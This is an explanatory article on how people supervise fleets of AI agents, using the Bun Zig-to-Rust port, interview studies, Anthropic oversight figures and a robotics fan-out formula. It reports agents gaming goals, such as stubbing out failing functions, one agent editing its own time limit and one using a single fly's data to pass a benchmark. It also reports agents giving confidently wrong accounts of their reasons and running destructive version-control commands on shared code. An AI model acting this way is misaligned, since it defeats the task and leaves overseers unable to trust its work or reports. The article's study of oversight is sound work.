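# Human supervision of many AI agents

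## Agents, fleets and delegated judgement

Human supervision of AI agents means giving them tasks, following what they do and answering for the results. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out over many steps, using tools to search files, run programs or edit documents without a fresh instruction each time. One person can now set dozens of agents to work at once on software, research, law or analysis. The supervisor remains responsible for their output, although they may produce far more of it than anyone could read.

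One well-documented case is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model working at the same time. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, while Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes the work step by step, including false starts, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He may be biased, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, he works there, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result works. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's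 coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

### How an agent works

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, divides an agent into two parts. A large language model interprets the user's goal and breaks it down into a plan, and an action layer carries out the plan through tools, memory and outside services. The agent may revise its plan many times as it works, for instance when a tool fails or a file contains something unexpected. A run produces an output (the result the user wanted) and a trace (the record of the agent's actions).

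In one stage of the Bun port, the goal was to fix the Rust compiler errors in one unit of the code. The workflow ran the compiler once and saved the errors to a file. An agent read them, worked out what to change and edited the source. The output was the corrected code, and the trace included a series of commits, which are changes saved in a version-control system, each with a short description.

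A language model alone turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that an agent differs because a loop around the model lets it observe, act and build up a memory of what has happened. He contrasts this with ordinary software by writing that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Plenty of older software also runs unattended. Data centres, for example, use programs that compare the state of their servers with a desired state and correct any difference, but a developer wrote those corrections beforehand. An agent generates its course of action during the run, within the limits of its tools, permissions and computing budget.

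A reviewer can read a conventional program before anyone runs it and work out much of what it will do, but an agent's course of action does not exist until the agent runs, so nobody can review it in advance. The supervisor can set the goal, instructions and permissions beforehand, but has to supervise everything else by watching the run or examining what it leaves behind.

### From one agent to a fleet

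A fleet is several agents working at the same time under one person or a small team. In the simplest kind, identical copies of an agent each do part of a large job. The agents in a fleet can also have different roles; for example, one writes and another checks. Many fleets have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results.

Passi and Singh describe a small fleet of this last kind, a system called Magentic-One. Its orchestrator directs four other agents: one writes code, one runs it, one handles files and one browses the web. Researchers asked the system which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the two city names, and the log was 7,230 words long.

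Sumner's fleet combined parallel copies with specialised roles. At its peak it had sixteen teams of four agents, spread over four working copies of the code. In each team one agent made a change, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled cleanly but released a block of memory immediately after handing it to an outside library to close later, so the library would have used memory that had already been released. About 50 "workflows", loops that Claude wrote and edited at Sumner's request, divided up the work. Sumner decided which loop to run next, and no single agent ran the whole project.

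Fleets also fail in ways that a single agent does not. About two minutes after Sumner set the fleet on all 1,448 Zig files, one agent ran a command that sets unfinished changes aside, another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards them. Each command is routine for a programmer working alone, but these agents shared one copy of the code and were disrupting each other's work. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid every version-control command except those that commit a specific file. Reading one agent's work closely would not have revealed much wrong, because the problem was how the agents' actions combined.

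### Delegating an action and delegating discretion

People have long handed tasks to machines that follow a procedure their designers fixed, such as sensors that monitor air quality. Someone who gives an agent a goal also leaves it to judge how to do the task, which Passi and Singh call delegating discretion.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on the study of human organisations to argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job. The properties of a task that affect how to delegate it include verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the result) and reversibility (how far the effects can be undone). A mathematical proof can be checked automatically, whereas open-ended research needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. People can revise a draft email but not a completed financial trade.

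The Bun port was favourable on both counts. Bun's test suite makes more than a million individual checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it works the same way whatever language Bun itself uses. Merging the new code into the project's main version also did not release it to ordinary users. These conditions let Sumner delegate a great deal, but he was selective about what he delegated.

Sumner kept the large decisions for himself. He chose to port the code all at once, and to have the Rust code follow the Zig code as closely as possible so that his team could still maintain it. Before any translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then compiled a second document on how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and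 tried the whole procedure on three files before running it on the rest.

During the run he mostly checked the workflows' output for signs of trouble. When he found a fault, he usually changed the loop that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. He also compared "a lot of the code" with the Zig original, though he gives no figure, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. The finished change added more than a million lines, and for most of them he relied on the two AI reviewers and the tests. He merged the code only after the full suite had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were running and tried a number of commands himself.

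### The gap between goal, plan and execution

An agent given discretion can make mistakes when it turns the user's goal into a plan and when it turns that plan into actions. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does.

Sumner ran into this problem when he asked for all the units of code to compile. Some agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which made the code compile but defeated the purpose, which was a working program. Agents also began adding long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Passi and Singh report something similar from tests of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past their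 time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

An error of this kind can also leave the output looking correct. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers gave an agent data on how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

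Bun had a similar problem. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old Zig version and broke in the new Rust one. One came from the size of a block of storage, which the Zig code set at 2,048 entries. The Rust version used 64, and a comment among its million lines described that figure as a temporary stand-in. Nobody replaced it before the merge, although two AI reviewers had checked every line and the whole test suite had passed. The change cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit.

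Sumner's team has since fixed all 19 regressions, and he counts 128 older bugs that the new version removes, so Bun's users are better off overall. But the 19 include only the regressions people had found by the time he wrote, and the tests, which were the main reason to trust the code, had not caught them.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each step before the agent continues, while a human on the loop watches the agent work and can step in. OpenAI promised some of both when it announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025. The system would ask permission before consequential actions, and users could interrupt it, take over or stop it at any time.

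Sumner was on the loop for most of the 11 days and in the loop at the merge, which required his decision. He could hardly have approved every step, because the agents made 6,502 commits, including 695 in the busiest hour, or roughly one every five seconds.

Passi and Singh object that both arrangements can reduce supervision to having a person somewhere in the process. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They argue that to intervene in time, people need to know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its work and have real control over it. They look for these conditions in how people steer agents before a run, monitor them during it and audit the results afterwards.

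### The scale of the work

Sumner directed 64 agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures that Raj reported the following month in *AI is now building AI*. At that volume, software does nearly all of the step-by-step checking. An automated monitor examines every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system looks at activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which people see about 50.

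Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, ranging from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at the next level down, where the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

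These figures are self-reported. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* noted, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The 26% therefore depends on how an AI system classified records about AI work, and a modest change in the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" could change the number considerably. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

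One outside review has since addressed a related question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how fast Anthropic's development is accelerating. It found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reported. That is consistent with an index in which people still direct or supervise the work. But Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, conceded that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

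Supervising agents already strains the attention of Anthropic's staff. By August, the agents that employees directed personally were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an account of a company study from October. Those hours measure computing and tool use, not necessarily useful work. Someone still has to deal with the output, and the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that in some teams reading all of it could take more than half the working week. A supervisor in that position will leave much of it unread. Can one person then still notice when something goes wrong and, if so, still change the outcome?

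## What supervisors do before, during and after the work

A supervisor can catch or prevent an agent's mistakes before, during or after a run. Research on oversight has mostly looked at the last stage, particularly at whether people spot errors in finished output. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked software developers what they do at all three stages.

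The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 people who used software agents at work, 12 of them daily. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. The interviews took place by video in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Participants explained in their own words what oversight meant to them, how they worked with agents and how they checked the results. The researchers then sorted recurring actions and complaints into themes and arrived at four forms of oversight work:

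- A priori control: setting an agent's limits and standing instructions before giving it a task.
- Co-planning: working out with the agent how to do the task.
- Real-time monitoring: watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- Post hoc review: checking and correcting the result.

The study is exploratory and cannot be used to estimate how common any of these practices is. Twelve of the participants worked at the researchers' own company, and most gave agents small jobs that took a minute or less. The interviewer asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect the questions.

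### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh set out four conditions that supervisors need to meet. Knowledge means having a realistic idea of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its settings change. Observation means being able to see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its output. Control means being able to direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools and data or forbidding certain actions. Timely intervention means pausing, redirecting, undoing or stopping the work before errors build up. Passi worked on both studies, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

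Intervention depends on the other three, so a pause button is not enough by itself. Passi and Singh found that the products they observed focused mostly on intervention and much less on knowledge and observation. They say this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

The framework helps explain why oversight failed in a given case, but it is less useful for deciding whether oversight is good enough, because it sets no threshold for "adequate" knowledge or "sufficient" observation.

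### Before the run

The developers in the interview study set limits through an agent's settings and standing instructions. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly updated a file that explained the project to every agent working on it, and considered this file the most important part of the set-up. Others put in much less effort. One used the default mode and had barely looked at the settings.

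Such limits can prevent mistakes that the supervisor has seen or can imagine. During the Bun port, for example, Sumner forbade most version-control commands only after his agents had disrupted each other's work by using them.

Several participants felt they had little control even with these tools. Most relied on the prompt for each task and made little use of standing instructions. One worked with agents that another team had set up, and had no say in which model they ran on. Others did not know what happened to the data, including customer data, that they sent to outside companies.

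Co-planning deals with misunderstandings about the particular task. One participant had learned from bad experience not to leave a whole project to an agent, because it would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it hours later and decide differently in another. Developers therefore draft a plan with the agent, question it, and split the work into pieces they can test separately. If the agent still misunderstands the task, some write the central piece of code themselves. Planning takes time, but changing a design is easier than changing finished code.

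The main difficulty is knowing how much detail to give an agent. One developer imagined a program for a trip from X to Y, with an instruction to add a break at T. An agent may only add T to the route, whereas a good programmer would see that the program also needs a new setting for the length of the stop. Experienced programmers also think about security and ease of maintenance without being told. Participants could not always predict how much of this they had to spell out for an agent, or when doing so would take more effort than the agent saved.

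Passi and Singh saw a similar problem in the computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork. The team there writes benchmark tasks, which are repeatable tests with fixed criteria, to find out whether agents can do ordinary laboratory analysis in a way that scientists would accept. Its members debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made data-handling functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so a pass would reveal little about the agent.

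Ryo, the lead researcher, compared the minimal and maximal prompts in a small experiment. The agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. The maximal prompt cost more to run, which surprised him because he had expected the agent to explore and write more with less guidance. A supervisor with real work to do still has to choose between writing out the method and leaving the agent to guess it, but need not worry about making the test too easy.

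People keep most of the planning for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took around ten actions per prompt.

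Users also seem to examine plans more critically than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because most individual commands are harmless and a user may reject a plan only to refine it. But plans are probably still better to ask users to review, because they are short, written in ordinary language, and presented when it is still easy to change course.

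### During the run

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their participants rarely watched agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did look at the reasoning or the action log only skimmed. The researchers suspect this was because participants had already divided the work into small pieces, which left little to watch. If so, the finding may not apply to agents that run for hours.

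Participants noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. A supervisor can tell from such signs that something may be wrong, but not what it is, and the agent's own commentary is unreliable. One participant estimated that the agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and just as confident then as when it was right. Correcting an agent in the middle of a run often failed. One developer found that the agent did not get back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

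Nobody can follow every step of a fast agent, so it helps to know which signals to look at. In one of the laboratory's benchmark tasks, an agent has to work out when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging through the air. Tracking software records the position of each leg tip in every video frame. The agent has to turn these positions into speeds, smooth out the noise and label the leg as swinging whenever its speed is above a cutoff. It should do this only for frames in which a second file shows the fly walking, because flies also move their legs to groom.

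Ryo first checks a plot of the fly's left and right front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that does not happen, he knows before the agent has labelled anything that something has gone wrong. He can do this check at a glance without reading code, but he has to know how flies walk.

The plot would not reveal every fault. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another language common in science, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, it can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors and the legs still alternate on the plot, but each label may describe the wrong moment.

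Passi and Singh use this case to illustrate real-time monitoring, although the team did not watch its agents continuously. It ran them under fixed conditions and examined the outputs, traces and logs afterwards. The case is good evidence about which signals are worth showing a supervisor, but not about whether a supervisor would catch the fault while the agent was still working.

The agent can also stop and ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that on complex tasks Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to watch all the time, but this works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

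When something goes wrong, the user's knowledge of the subject seems to help. Among sessions from October to April that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of those with expert users still ended in a success backed by hard evidence, compared with 4% of those with novices. Anthropic adjusted for the kind and estimated value of the work. But its classifier judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

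### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February data also show that more experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often, but interrupted more often too. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

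Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. It suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt. Once the prompts are gone, the user can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions may go up even if the user catches fewer mistakes. Anthropic mentions that the figures may also reflect experienced users taking on harder tasks and default settings that pushed newcomers towards step-by-step approval. The figures are averages by level of experience, so they do not establish that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt more.

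Users interrupt Claude for several reasons, and not all of them reflect vigilance. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so a low rate of intervention is not necessarily a bad sign.

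To distinguish between the two readings, we would need to know when the agents made mistakes. Researchers could then give new and experienced users similar tasks with the same permission settings, and count how many mistakes each group stopped before they did damage and how often each group interrupted an agent that had made no mistake. Experienced users should stop more of the mistakes, and stop them sooner, if experience improves attention, but miss more of them if it makes users complacent, however often they interrupt.

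Parts of such a study already exist. *When to Intervene?* (2026) marks 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents browsing the web, editing documents and spreadsheets, and working across applications. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how many steps people take relative to the agent, how far into a run they intervene, and whether they then hand control back. The missing part is a set of runs with both kinds of record, from people with different amounts of experience.

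Later figures suggest that approving individual actions has become a weaker safeguard. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval. Careful users would also approve most requests if most requests were safe, but in Anthropic's own test people blocked fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

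Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. Since 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to prompting the user. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

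The August article gives no new interruption rates, but the change of default could help explain the earlier rise in interruptions. Newcomers now start without step-by-step prompts. If they interrupt about as often as experienced users did in the February data, the rise probably came more from the prompts disappearing than from growing skill.

### After the run

People check individual steps less often as tasks get more complex. On Claude's public API, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, and it considers both figures upper bounds. Supervisors have to catch any mistakes in the unchecked steps when they review the finished work.

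Developers in the interview study talked about this review more than any other form of oversight. They usually open a display of the changed lines and look at the most important parts first, then the rest. How thorough they are depends on what the code is for. One participant read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how his part of a larger system worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration.

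Agents' code is slow to read, like any code that someone else wrote. One developer spent quite a while working out where and how to make a change as small as a font size. An agent asked to fix one fault may also change other parts of the code, so developers feel they have to review everything again after each correction. Many take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code is right.

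Tests can catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. They missed both Bun's undersized block of storage and the agent that used one fly's data for the whole group. To find the fly shortcut, the researchers needed a record of the agent's steps and knowledge of the laboratory's methods. They saw that the agent had in effect duplicated one animal's data, and judged the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

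Reconstructing what an agent did is often hard. Passi and Singh point out that the relevant records are scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory. Even a complete log may not show why the agent chose a particular tool or relaxed a constraint. Supervisors can't rely on the agent's own explanation to fill that gap, because it can be coherent but incomplete or wrong.

Some developers hand part of the review to other agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), review was the supervisory task that developers delegated most extensively. One developer ran separate checks for security and data loss, gaps in the tests, and needless complexity, after finding that a reviewer told to cover everything tends to give generic advice. Developers also reviewed work themselves after several rounds of AI review, because they found that people and agents catch different errors.

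Supervisors can still correct most work in a review at the end, but they have to control irreversible actions earlier, through permissions or an approval step. In Anthropic's February sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though Claude itself did the classifying.

### Several agents at once

A person supervising one agent plans the work, monitors it and then reviews it, but a person supervising several may be planning one job while a second runs and a third waits for review. *ParallelPilot* (2026) draws on interviews with 14 people to identify five practices for working this way: planning the tasks, isolating the agents from one another, logging what each has done, observing them, and triaging, or deciding which agent needs attention first.

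The researchers built these practices into a tool and tested it with 16 participants, who completed more units of work, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. Their control over the agents did not improve, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest gain. Participants knew when an agent needed them but not always how to steer it, and some felt they knew the code less well once the tool did the tracking.

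## How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics engineers were already asking how many robots one person could supervise two decades ago, when they wanted a single operator to run several search robots. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed a formula for estimating this number from only two durations. The formula also applies to AI agents, although some of its assumptions fit them badly.

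### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a robot that travels in the direction its operator sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long the robot keeps making acceptable progress without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand its situation and give it a new command. For an AI agent, neglect time runs from when the supervisor starts it until it finishes, gets stuck or goes wrong. Interaction time covers checking the result and setting up the next task.

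Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention. It takes up 10 of every 40 minutes, or a quarter of the supervisor's time. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work, is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs ten minutes of the supervisor's time, one person can supervise 30/10 + 1 = 4 agents without making any of them wait. The supervisor spends ten minutes each with agents A, B, C and D. When the supervisor finishes with D, A has worked for 30 minutes and has a result ready, so the supervisor is always busy. A fifth agent would lengthen the round to 50 minutes but wouldn't increase output, because the supervisor would still handle one result every ten minutes.

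Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), count only the robots that are active at a given moment, so the "+ 1" applies only if a robot keeps working while its supervisor attends to it. A car moves while its driver steers it, but a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, then runs for days or months. Most AI agents also stop while the supervisor reads their work. Of the four agents in the example, Olsen and Wood would count only the three that are working while the supervisor checks the fourth.

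A supervisor with one such agent has 30 free minutes in every 40. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) examines how a robot's autonomy and interface together determine how much of this time an operator can use for other robots. Longer unattended runs create more free time only if each interaction does not also take longer. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator ends up worse off.

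If an AI agent works for 30 minutes and its output takes 10 minutes to check, fan-out is 30/10 + 1, or 4. If the agent works for an hour instead and produces twice as much to check, fan-out is 60/20 + 1, which is still 4. If a faster model does the original task in 15 minutes and the result still takes 10 minutes to check, fan-out falls to 2.5, although the supervisor is no worse off. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. Fan-out is an estimate of how many agents will fill a supervisor's day, but a poor measure of how much work gets done.

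### Why the real number is usually lower

The formula assumes that the agents are independent, that switching between them takes no time or effort, and that the quality of the work and of the checking doesn't depend on the number of agents. It also assumes a known neglect time, which has proved hard to measure even for simple robots.

Olsen and Wood first measured how long a robot could work unattended by placing a simulated robot at a random location, giving it a goal and timing it until it failed or arrived. The results were much too high. Recordings of people using the robots showed that operators redirected a robot well before it reached a dead end, and gave it short, safe goals because they did not trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring the time from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another.

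*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, and the operator's belief helps determine how close the pair come to that limit. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could run.

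Caution tends to limit how many robots one person supervises. With AI agents, people could easily make the opposite mistake, because a robot that hits a tree stops where its operator can see it, while the agent that used one fly to represent a whole group went on to produce a plausible answer. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a milder form of this problem in robots that were closing in fast on a target while heading into a dead end. A supervisor who misjudges how well agents are doing will leave them alone for too long and take on too many, and the formula will appear to justify that number.

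Experiments with robots give a rough idea of scale. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight in Olsen and Wood's simulated searches. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) puts the figure from earlier work at eight to twelve. Neither number transfers directly to agents that write code or legal analysis. Olsen and Wood expected the plateau to depend heavily on the task, and the 2014 study found tasks with no plateau.

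Operators can go well beyond these numbers if one command reaches many robots, because they spend the interaction time only once for the whole group. Sumner did much the same when he corrected a workflow instead of individual files. Checking doesn't scale the same way, because 64 agents given the same correct instruction can still make 64 different mistakes.

Later versions of the model include the time lost in switching between robots, differences between kinds of robots, and waiting, which Cummings and colleagues added. Waiting matters even at a fan-out of 4, because real agents finish at irregular times rather than every ten minutes. Two or three may need help at once, and then none for a while.

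### Fifteen agents in one day

A supervisor with more agents than the formula allows is a harder case. For example, a supervisor might have 15 agents like those above, each with 30 minutes of neglect time and 10 of interaction time, and spend six hours of an eight-hour day on review. These figures are invented to illustrate the consequences over a day.

If the agents wait for review, a full round takes 150 minutes, and each agent works for only 30 of them. The supervisor reads all 36 results that the agents deliver in a day, but four agents would deliver just as many.

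If each agent moves to the next task on a prepared list without waiting, it delivers 16 results in eight hours, and the fleet delivers 240. The supervisor still reads 36 of them, or 15%, and the other 204 go out unread.

Suppose that 2% of results have a serious defect, and that the supervisor catches 70% of the defects in the results they read. The 240 results contain 4.8 serious defects on an average day. If the supervisor picks the 36 results at random, they will include about 0.7 of these defects, and the supervisor will catch about 0.5.

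| Arrangement | Results a day | Read | Serious defects | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents that wait | 36 | 36 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 15 agents that wait | 36 | 36 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 15 agents that do not wait | 240 | 36 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

The supervisor reads the same amount and catches the same number of defects in every row. When the agents stop waiting, output rises almost sevenfold and missed defects rise twentyfold. That may be a good tradeoff for prototypes, where 204 extra results could easily be worth four extra faults a day, but it would be a poor one for payments or court filings.

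Reading more carefully would barely help. A perfect reader would catch 0.7 defects a day instead of 0.5, because nearly all the defects are in results that nobody opens. Reading twice as fast with no loss of accuracy would raise the number caught from 0.5 to 1.0. Halving the agents' defect rate would help more, cutting missed defects from 4.3 a day to about 2.1 without any extra work for the supervisor. Reading all 240 results would take 40 hours a day, or nearly seven people reviewing for six hours each.

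The supervisor could also choose better which results to check. If the 36 riskiest results contained half of the defects, and the supervisor could identify those results, the number of defects caught would rise to 1.7. Automatic triage is meant to make that selection. Foster lists allocating attention as the central concern in overseeing agents, whereas for conventional software it was giving commands.

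The example keeps the supervisor's catch rate at 70% all day, which is optimistic because attention tends to fall over a long run of reviews.

### Switching and dependent tasks

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. The operator looks over all the robots and decides which needs attention, recalls what that robot was doing, works out a solution, and enters the command. Someone with a single robot can mostly skip the first two parts, and both take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Goodrich add that short-term memory is limited, and that an operator has to remember the state and abilities of every robot.

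If the supervisor needs five minutes to recall each agent's task, interaction time rises from 10 minutes to 15 and fan-out falls from 4 to 3. With 15 agents that don't wait, the supervisor reads 24 results a day, or 10% of the total, instead of 36, and catches about one defect every three days on average. The time needed to recall a task may also grow with the number of agents. If each agent beyond the first adds one minute to the original 10-minute interaction, a review takes 24 minutes with 15 agents, and the supervisor reads 15 results a day, or 6%.

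Dependencies between tasks affect the two arrangements differently. Agents lose time when they wait for review. If each task needs the checked result of the previous one, 15 agents are no faster than one, and 15 tasks take ten hours.

When agents do not wait for the supervisor, errors spread into later work. Suppose a final report draws on 15 earlier results, each with a 2% chance of a serious defect. The chance that at least one is defective is 26%. If the supervisor reads 15% of the results and corrects the defects found, the chance falls only to about 24%. The supervisor may also find a defect after several other agents have built on it, and then has to decide how much of their work to redo.

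Some faults arise only when several agents' work is combined. Fifteen agents make 105 pairs, and any two agents that share files can interfere with each other, as Sumner's did when one set aside changes that another was still making. The interaction times in the formula don't include checking for these faults. Olsen and Goodrich describe a physical version, in which robots that start in the same corner run into each other and adding more makes things worse.

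### Span of control and acceptable error

Managers face a comparable limit called span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can direct reliably. Organisations have never settled on a single figure for it. Tomašev and colleagues review research showing that it depends on the goal, the field, and how much an organisation values reliability compared with cost. Sensitive work may justify supervising fewer people more closely than routine work requires. In February 2026, they treated it as an open question how many AI agents an expert can oversee "without excessive fatigue, and with an acceptably low error rate".

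Fan-out cannot answer that question, because it measures only the point at which the supervisor runs out of time. The 15-agent example can answer it, but only after someone decides what error rate is acceptable. Suppose again that the agents do not wait and the supervisor reads 36 results a day. If no more than 1.5% of results may go out with a serious defect, the limit is six agents. They deliver 96 results a day, and the supervisor reads 37.5% of them. If no more than 1% may go out with a serious defect, the limit is three agents.

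If the tolerance is 0.5%, even one agent is too many, because a reader who misses 30% of defects still leaves a defect rate of 0.6% after reading everything. If the tolerance is 2%, there is no limit, because the agents meet the standard without review. The same person can therefore supervise none, three, six or any number of the same agents, depending on the tolerance.

To make this calculation for real work, a supervisor needs to know how often agents produce defects and how often the reader overlooks them. The second rate is much harder to learn. Reading 36 randomly chosen results a day would turn up about ten serious defects in a month of 20 working days, which is enough for a rough estimate of how often agents produce defects that the reader can recognise. To find out how many the reader overlooks, someone would have to plant known defects or have a second person check the same results.

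### How many agents developers run

Developers who already supervise several agents mostly run far fewer than 15. In the interviews behind *ParallelPilot*, eight of the 14 developers usually had three sessions open at once, and most had between two and four. Each developer's peak was usually between three and eight, although one described distributing small, isolated problems across 20 cloud sessions.

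These numbers are close to the fan-out of 4 in the example, but they are weak evidence of a limit. All 14 developers worked in one research organisation and were recruited through an invitation for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions. Nobody tested whether they would have done better with fewer sessions or more.

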